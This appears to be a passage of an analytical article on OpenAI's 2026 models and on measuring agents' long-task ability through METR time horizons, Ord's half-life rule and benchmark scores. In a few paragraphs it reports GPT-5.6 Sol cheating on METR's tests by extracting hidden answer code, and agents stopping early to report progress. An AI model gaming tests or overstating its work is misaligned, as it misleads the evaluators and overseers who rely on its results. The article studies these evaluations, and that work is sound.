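This came two months after OpenAI named GPT-5.5, and it doesn't define a generation. Taken literally, it makes GPT-5.6 a new generation too, and OpenAI did call Sol "a next-generation model". It had advertised GPT-5.5 as "a new class of intelligence" and later advertised Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". It would be hard to tell from these slogans alone which model got the whole number.

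At the launch briefing, Brockman called Astra a "generational leap". The phrase fits the name, but he was describing the model and did not explain why Spud was not named GPT-6. OpenAI has never said that a model's number depends on how it was built, although readers in April had assumed so.

### From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2

The new system soon produced a less tidy sequence. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.1 Terra after Astra's debut. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra apparently skipped 6.1.

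The table gives launch prices and the cost of the same job as before, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens. In practice the number varies, and OpenAI says its newer models often need fewer.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million tokens read / written | 200,000 read, 20,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Spud) | 23 April | $5 / $30 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July, after a preview from 26 June | $5 / $30 | $1.60 |
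| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same as Sol | $2.50 / $15 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same as Sol | $1 / $6 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 / $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 / $40 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 / $10 | $0.60 |

Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, so OpenAI had presumably cut its price by November. He also points to a larger saving for agents. OpenAI charges a much lower "cached" rate when a model rereads material the system kept from an earlier step, and that rate fell from $1 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 50 steps processes five million tokens, which would cost $50 at GPT-6 Astra's full rate, $5 at its cached rate, and $2 at GPT-6.2 Astra's cached rate.

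## What makes a task long-horizon, and how is a model's ability at such tasks measured?

"Long" can describe the hours a person would need for a task, the number of steps that depend on one another, the time an agent spends running, or the amount of text involved. These can differ greatly for the same task.

OpenAI's finance team used Codex to review 24,771 K-1s, US tax forms that report a partner's share of a business's income, totaling 71,637 pages. If each page were as long as a novel's, they would contain about 31 million tokens, or 31 times GPT-5.5's largest context window. A person who needed five minutes per form would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. But the forms are almost independent of each other, so the longest chain of dependent steps is only reading a form, checking it and recording the result. The running time therefore depends mostly on how many agents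 the budget allows. One agent that took a minute per form would need 17 days, while a hundred working in parallel would need about four hours.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes its main measurements on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

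*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly defines a task as long-horizon if the outcome depends on keeping track of the state of the work, handling dependencies, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. The paper's main example is an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. Those two mattered most, but counting actions or minutes would not identify them.

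The same paper warns that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A long running time, such as a company's report that its agent worked for a whole day, is therefore weak evidence of ability on its own, because the agent may have been stuck for most of it. A short running time isn't a bad sign either. METR finds that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. For this reason, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, regardless of how long the agent takes.

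A larger context window helps with only one kind of length, the amount of text. It delays compaction, but the model still has to choose the right next step and notice when something has gone wrong. If each of the 98 actions had added 2,000 tokens, the session would have fitted easily into the smaller of GPT-5.5's two windows, and the agent could still have messaged the wrong person. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's long coding tasks even though both offered windows of about a million tokens, so window size can't explain the difference.

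### Why errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps and every one must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it with probability of about 90%, though someone who tried both agents on single steps would hardly notice a difference. On a job of 1,000 steps, the better agent's chance of success falls to about 37%.

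This calculation treats every error as fatal, but an agent can notice that a test has failed and fix the cause. If it makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It then does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. If it repairs only half of its errors, its success rate is 61%. In general, with an error rate e per step, a repair rate r and n steps, the chance of success is (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

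In practice, repair is less effective than this formula implies. It takes extra steps, which can also go wrong, and later repairs take more work. If an agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet at step 5 and doesn't notice until step 80, it may have to redo most of the job. Some errors can't be undone. The agent in the earlier example could have changed the account's name back, but the wrong person may already have read the message.

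Errors also tend to share causes. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start can carry out the other 99 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. The arithmetic explains why small gains in reliability matter so much on long jobs, but finding out how a particular model will do requires running it on tasks of different lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure that most people now mean by a model's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take people. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning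 and better use of tools. The first two correspond to e and r above.

METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, METR treats it as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, often from an expert.

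Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. In March, METR (2026) listed 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

METR's staff then connect the model to a harness and try it on a small set of practice tasks, where they can fix problems unrelated to its ability. After that, the model attempts every task in the main set six to eight times, within a limit on time and tokens. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR also uses software and human reviewers to find attempts that passed by cheating, for example by finding the expected answer in a file.

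The third step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own h and β, chosen so that the curve fits its passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty.

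METR also groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives tasks in larger families less weight, so that a model can't get a high score by being good at only one kind of puzzle. Each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task in a family of its own.

The last step is to read the horizons off the curve. For a success rate p, the task length is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

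For example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1. If β is 0.6, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is about one hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how much work you can safely hand over to them.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that has failed at a task several times may well keep failing, even if the task is shorter than its horizon.

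People who want to use an agent at work would often rather know its 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If a faulty checker made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's data also fit a simpler rule. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would take. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

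$$p(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of ten hours succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks. A 20-hour task is like two ten-hour tasks in a row, so the agent succeeds 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is the half-life multiplied by ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, which comes to about 3.2 hours. Its 99% horizon is about nine minutes.

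This is the same as the 100-step calculation, but with minutes instead of steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a half-life of about 69 steps. The table compares Ord's rule with METR's curve for a ten-hour horizon and a slope of 1.

| Time a person would need | Success under Ord's rule | Success on a METR curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 91% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 76% |
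| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |

The two mostly agree up to the horizon and diverge beyond it. Telling which is right would require many very long tasks, and METR has few.

Ord's rule also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to get through two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days' work right.

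The evidence for a constant failure rate was suggestive when Ord wrote. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about 0.25, while a constant failure rate predicts 0.322, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. His curve fitted some models better than METR's did and others worse, and he called for a formal comparison. He argued that a constant failure rate, if confirmed, would suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

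In March 2026 METR compared about a dozen ways of drawing the curve by checking how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. This supports part of Ord's account, because with a common slope the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is constant. A Weibull curve, which generalizes Ord's by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task, did about as well as METR's usual curve.

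People's success rates seem to fall more slowly on longer tasks than Ord's rule predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting mistakes, but he also points out that a mix of strong and weak workers would produce a similar curve even if each had a constant failure rate. The data don't show which explanation is right.

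### Objections, and what METR says about them

#### There are too few long tasks

METR's original set had very few tasks near the limit of what good models could do. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were machine-learning jobs or hacking exercises, and the post points out that AI companies were training their models for such work. That training could make a model look more generally capable than it was, even if the company wasn't cheating.

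METR has since added tasks, but a few tasks can still change a result a lot. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. METR concluded that the choice of tasks is the biggest source of uncertainty in its results.

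#### The error bars are wide

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the range was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks, leaving few to show where its ability ended.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of guessed lengths are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than listed, since some are in that group only because their lengths were overestimated. Counting every task above eight hours as eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

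The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the real model's curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. The hypothetical model's 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect from a better model.

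METR responds that most reasonable changes to its method leave the result inside the published interval. Most of these changes would lower recent models' 50% horizons. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. None of its variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so the trend across models is more trustworthy than the horizon estimated for any one model.

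Time horizons can double at a steady rate even when progress is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

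#### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly have results that a computer can check. People at work also have to know things like what a colleague agreed to last month, or ask what a customer meant. METR acknowledges this limitation and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and score lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it.

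Critics think the gap is very large. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The METR-style estimates are shaky because Naam converted them from scores on a different index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain by the conversion alone. In a more direct test, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

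Both results show why a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for a day and a half, though neither shows that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

#### The harness and budget affect the score

Like other scores on long tasks, a time horizon depends partly on the harness and the token budget, since a model with a tight limit might run out of tokens before it finishes. METR says it uses the practice tasks to choose a suitable harness and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, which makes unfairly low scores less likely. But a company's product may give the same model different tools or a different amount of time than METR did, so the model can do better or worse there.

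In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

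### Can METR's tasks still measure the newest models?

By METR's own account, the tasks it had before November mostly could not give reliable measurements for the most capable models of 2026. When it released the larger test set in January, METR (2026) wrote that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could solve almost everything in it. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its main page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page also listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

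By June, METR did not consider any of its three time-horizon figures for Sol a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, instead of those figures, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

METR published new measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These additions address two of the complaints, that the tasks were too short and too tidy. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of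 METR's own post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer. To time three people on a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay for three months of skilled work, and some of those people might fail the task. It can use estimates instead, but those are less accurate than measured times.

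### What other tests count as success

Companies usually announce new models with percentages on fixed sets of tasks. OpenAI used the following four, among others, for GPT-5.5.

- Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent complex jobs at the command line that require planning and several tools. An attempt succeeds if automatic tests find the right result at the end, however the agent got there.
- OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a computer on its own, for example by clicking and typing in ordinary programs. A script checks the result, such as whether the right values are in a spreadsheet.
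- GDPval asks for finished pieces of office and professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compare the model's version with one by a human professional, and the score OpenAI reports is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.
- Expert-SWE is OpenAI's internal set of long coding tasks, with an estimated median human time of 20 hours. Because the set is internal, outsiders can't check the time estimates or how OpenAI decides that an attempt has succeeded.

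Expert-SWE comes closest to measuring long tasks, but its scores are easy to misread. Its median task takes 20 hours, so half the tasks take less. A model that solved all of the shorter half and 46% of the longer half would score 73%, which is what GPT-5.5 got. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with a model that fails most tasks longer than 20 hours. Checking this would require the success rate at each task length. METR's method uses those rates, but a single percentage leaves them out.

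## How well did GPT-5.5 and its successors do on long tasks?

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on long tasks, as Brockman had promised, but the improvement was modest. On Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal set of long coding tasks, the score rose from 68.5% to 73.1%. That is about what seven weeks of ordinary progress in 2026 would produce, or slightly less. GPT-6 Astra brought a larger improvement in September, at least on some tests. But in October, agents doing real research work at OpenAI still couldn't finish most two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

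### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because GPT-5.4 already succeeded on most tasks, the improvement is easier to interpret as a drop in failures. The failure rate fell from 24.9% to 17.3%, so on similar jobs GPT-5.5 would leave 31% fewer failures for someone to clean up.

The table shows the same calculation for six of the tests in OpenAI's announcement. On GDPval, a "failure" means the experts preferred the human professional's work.

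| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Reduction in failures | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-SWE (long coding tasks) | 68.5% | 73.1% | 15% | No score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 75.1% | 82.7% | 31% | 69.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 75.0% | 78.7% | 15% | 78.0% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 11% | 80.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (problems from real software projects) | 57.7% | 58.6% | 2% | 64.3% |
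| GeneBench (genetics and biology data) | 19.0% | 25.0% | 7% | No score |

The scores don't show that GPT-5.5 improved especially on long tasks. Its failures fell about twice as much on Terminal-Bench as on Expert-SWE, where the median task takes a person an estimated 20 hours. The tests differ in many other ways, though, so this doesn't rule out a special improvement on long work.

GeneBench requires a model to analyse biological data in several stages, cope with errors and hidden confounders, and choose suitable statistical methods. According to OpenAI, the tasks often correspond to projects that take scientific experts several days. GPT-5.5 scored 25%, compared with 73% on Expert-SWE, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 33.2% on GeneBench. Whether GPT-5.5 can do a 20-hour task therefore depends on the kind of task.

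#### How much of the gain could be chance?

OpenAI published no error bars with these scores, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks in Expert-SWE. If there were 200 tasks and each model tried each one once, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, assuming independent results. That is almost as large as the 4.6-point gain. With 1,000 tasks it would be about two points, and chance would be a much less likely explanation for the gain. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise than this, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate by how much.

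The GDPval results suggest that a gap of two points may not mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro, supposedly the more accurate version, scored 82.3%, below both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Experts may like its documents less, or differences of this size may be mostly noise. The 0.9-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is even smaller.

GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on all six tests in the table and on most of the others in the announcement, and that consistency is somewhat reassuring. It also used fewer tokens on the three coding tests, so its higher scores there didn't come simply from writing more.

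OpenAI ran the models at their "xhigh" reasoning setting, in a research environment that could give slightly different results from ChatGPT. A user who chose a faster setting would probably have got worse results from both models.

#### Why Expert-SWE does not show a 20-hour time horizon

GPT-5.5's 73.1% score on Expert-SWE is an average over tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model's 50% time horizon on these tasks was above or below 20 hours.

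The 20-hour figure is only an estimate. If OpenAI's guesses are about as rough as METR's, a task listed at 20 hours might take five hours or 80. These errors would partly cancel out in the median, unless the guesses tended to be too high or tended to be too low.

OpenAI published no Expert-SWE scores for other companies' models. Because the test is internal, its tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but readers have to trust OpenAI about what the tasks involve and whether its training environments resembled them. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is more trustworthy than the 73.1% score itself, since a test that is too easy would probably be too easy for both models.

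### How much longer could the tasks be?

Under Ord's rule, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, one can convert a change in score into a change in task length. If two models attempt tasks of the same length, the ratio of their time horizons is

$$\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\ln p_{\text{old}}}{\ln p_{\text{new}}}$$

where p is each model's success rate. For Expert-SWE this gives ln(0.685)/ln(0.731), or about 1.21. GPT-5.5 could therefore take on tasks about 21% longer than GPT-5.4 could, with the same chance of success. A person who trusted GPT-5.4 with five-hour jobs could give GPT-5.5 jobs of about six hours.

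The length of the tasks cancels out of the formula, so an error in the 20-hour estimate doesn't affect the result. But the formula assumes that all the tasks are equally long, which they aren't, so the result is rough. The same calculation gives 51% for Terminal-Bench, 20% for OSWorld-Verified and 3% for SWE-Bench Pro. METR's curve gives 25% for Expert-SWE if its slope is 1, and 45% if it is 0.6.

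In January, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024. At that rate, they would grow by 46% in the 49 days between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean growth of 32% over the same period. Both figures fall between the 21% from Expert-SWE and the 51% from Terminal-Bench, and the assumptions matter enough that GPT-5.5 could easily have been exactly on trend.

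The April reports were right that Spud would be better at long tasks, but it was not a different kind of model, as some readers may have expected from them. Brockman had predicted "way longer time horizons" for OpenAI's models generally. An increase of a fifth, or even a half, doesn't really fit that phrase, though several such increases in a row would.

### Better use of a long context window

GPT-5.5 improved most clearly in its use of very long inputs. In the MRCR test, a model has to find a particular one of eight similar items in a long conversation, such as the third of eight poems about the same animal. On conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. In Graphwalks, a model has to follow connections through a large network written out as text. On one of the test's two types of question, the score at one million tokens rose from 9.4%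 to 45.4%.

GPT-5.4 could already accept about a million tokens, but it seems to have lost track of much of what was in them. GPT-5.5 therefore made the window more useful without making it any larger. How well the model used the window mattered more than its size, which the videos had promised would reach two million tokens.

GPT-5.5 showed little or no gain on MRCR for shorter inputs. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens it scored 83.1%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 86.0%, and it did better only on longer inputs. An ordinary bug fix might never use that many tokens. The context window in Codex held only 400,000 tokens, so mainly developers using the API could benefit from the gains on the longest inputs.

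Scores on MRCR doubled, while failures on Expert-SWE fell by only 15%. This may be because finding earlier material is just one part of a long task.

### What outsiders measured

METR's main page listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, so the obvious independent check was missing. METR says it publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR has a number it "can stand behind", but that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. The missing GPT-5.5 estimate could mean that METR didn't test the model, hadn't finished, or didn't trust the result.

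OpenAI's other models allow a rough guess at GPT-5.5's horizon. METR first estimated a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, then used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate by 55%, to about three and a half hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, had a horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. If horizons grew at a constant rate between those two models, GPT-5.5's would have been about nine hours in April.

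This guess is not much more reliable than the figure for Sol, whose 95% confidence interval METR gives as five to 40 hours. The ends of that interval put GPT-5.5 anywhere from about five to 25 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart in February, and below Claude Mythos. But METR did not consider its figure for Sol robust, so this comparison is weak evidence that OpenAI was four months behind.

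OpenAI's announcement also included results from MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose and combine outside tools to complete a request. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI, created the test and ran the evaluation. GPT-5.5 scored 75.3%, up from 70.6% for GPT-5.4. That is about 16% fewer failures, close to the reduction OpenAI found on Expert-SWE and OSWorld-Verified. However, GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7, which scored 79.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 78.2%.

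### What early users reported

The most detailed early accounts come from people OpenAI chose to quote at launch, so they are bound to be favourable. Some of these people also sell products that depend on OpenAI's models. A few of the accounts are still informative because they describe what the model did.

Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, made the best comparison. He had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. He later restored the broken version and asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to fix it. Only GPT-5.5 produced the same kind of rewrite as the engineer. The test used a real problem with a known good answer, but it was only one problem, and Shipper might not have told the story if both models had failed.

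Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of the design company MagicPath, had GPT-5.5 merge hundreds of changes into a version of the code that had also changed a lot. The model did it in one attempt, in about 20 minutes. That is the agent's running time, which is a poor guide to how long a person would have needed. An engineer asked GPT-5.5 to redesign a text editor's comment system, left it alone, and came back to a series of 12 linked code changes that was "nearly complete", so someone still had to find what was missing and finish it.

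OpenAI's finance team said that Codex helped it finish its review of tax forms two weeks faster than the year before. The time saved came from splitting up many short tasks, and the team may also have changed other parts of the process. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, used GPT-5.5 Pro to analyse the activity of nearly 28,000 genes in 62 samples. He thought the resulting report would have taken his team months, but he didn't have them do the work to check.

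#### Runs that stop too early

Cursor's chief executive praised GPT-5.5 for not stopping early, implying that the older model did. If you ask an agent to update 40 files overnight and it stops after 30 to report good progress, the job is unfinished in the morning and the agent has sat idle for the rest of the night, even if all 30 changes are correct.

Stopping early is partly a habit, and a company may be able to train it away without making the model better at solving problems. If GPT-5.4 gave up on one in 20 of the Expert-SWE tasks it could have solved, removing only that habit would raise its score from 68.5% to 72.1%, most of the way to GPT-5.5's result. OpenAI hasn't said how often either model gave up, so there's no way to tell how much of the gain came from persistence.

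An agent can also stop to ask a question. This is sensible before deleting customer records, but annoying when the question is what to name a temporary file and nobody is there to answer. OpenAI says Astra handles this better. In Codex, it can send a question and continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits before making consequential decisions.

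OpenAI also admitted that the models before Astra had a related fault. They sometimes treated a message sent during a job as a new goal and lost track of the original request. For example, if a user asked during a long repair why a test was slow, the agent might start speeding up the test and abandon the repair. Users are more likely to interrupt a longer job, so this fault would have mattered most on the long jobs that April's reports were about.

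### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

By September OpenAI had replaced or dropped the tests it used in April. It replaced Terminal-Bench 2.0 with version 4.0 and OSWorld-Verified with OSWorld 2.0, and it left Expert-SWE, GDPval and SWE-Bench Pro out of the Astra announcement. The old tests were probably becoming too easy to separate the best models. As a result, GPT-5.5 and Astra can't be compared on the long tasks used for either launch. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on version 2.0, but the new version seems to be harder, since Sol, which came out after GPT-5.5, scored only 37.3% on it.

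MRCR is one of the few tests in both announcements. On its longest inputs, OpenAI's successive models scored 36.6% (GPT-5.4), 74.0% (GPT-5.5), 73.8% (Sol) and 96.3% (Astra). Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on inputs half as long.

The following scores are from OpenAI's announcement of Astra. The last column gives the best score it lists for a model from Anthropic.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model |
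|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% (Opus 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |
| Database migration (internal) | 42.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% (Fable 5.1) |

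Astra's gains over Sol depended heavily on the test. It failed about a third fewer tasks than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only 5% fewer on DeepSWE, another coding test. Under Ord's rule, these scores correspond to tasks about 80% and 6% longer, respectively. At METR's 89-day doubling time, task length would grow about 71% in the ten weeks between Sol's preview and Astra's release.

On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. These times come from OpenAI's simulations, and a user's own could differ. The scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed.

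Some of what Astra's users notice will come from the harness. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI launched this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks. It should reduce how much detail is lost in compaction, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of Astra with and without the notes, so their effect on long jobs is unknown.

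Independent results were more modest than OpenAI's launch material. Willison (2026) quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gave both Astra and Sol 61 on its general index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's index for coding agents, Astra scored two points higher than Sol at about the same cost and matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

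All of these tests use tasks prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead looks at the work the company's own researchers give to coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it without human help.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

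GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 68.5% on Expert-SWE, a set of tasks with a median length of 20 hours. That month, OpenAI's agents finished only 13% of real tasks less than half that long without help. The tasks are of different kinds, and the agents may not all have used GPT-5.4. But task length can't explain the gap, because the agents did worse on the shorter tasks. A researcher's request probably leaves out a lot that a colleague would already know, and there may be no automatic test to show when the agent has gone wrong.

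Fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, with the tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoint of each range), gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. Two points always fit such a curve perfectly, so they can't test its shape, and the March estimate lies outside the range of the data. But a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October strongly suggests a horizon of roughly two hours. This is about a fifth of METR's 11.3-hour estimate for Sol, and OpenAI had a newer model than Sol by then.

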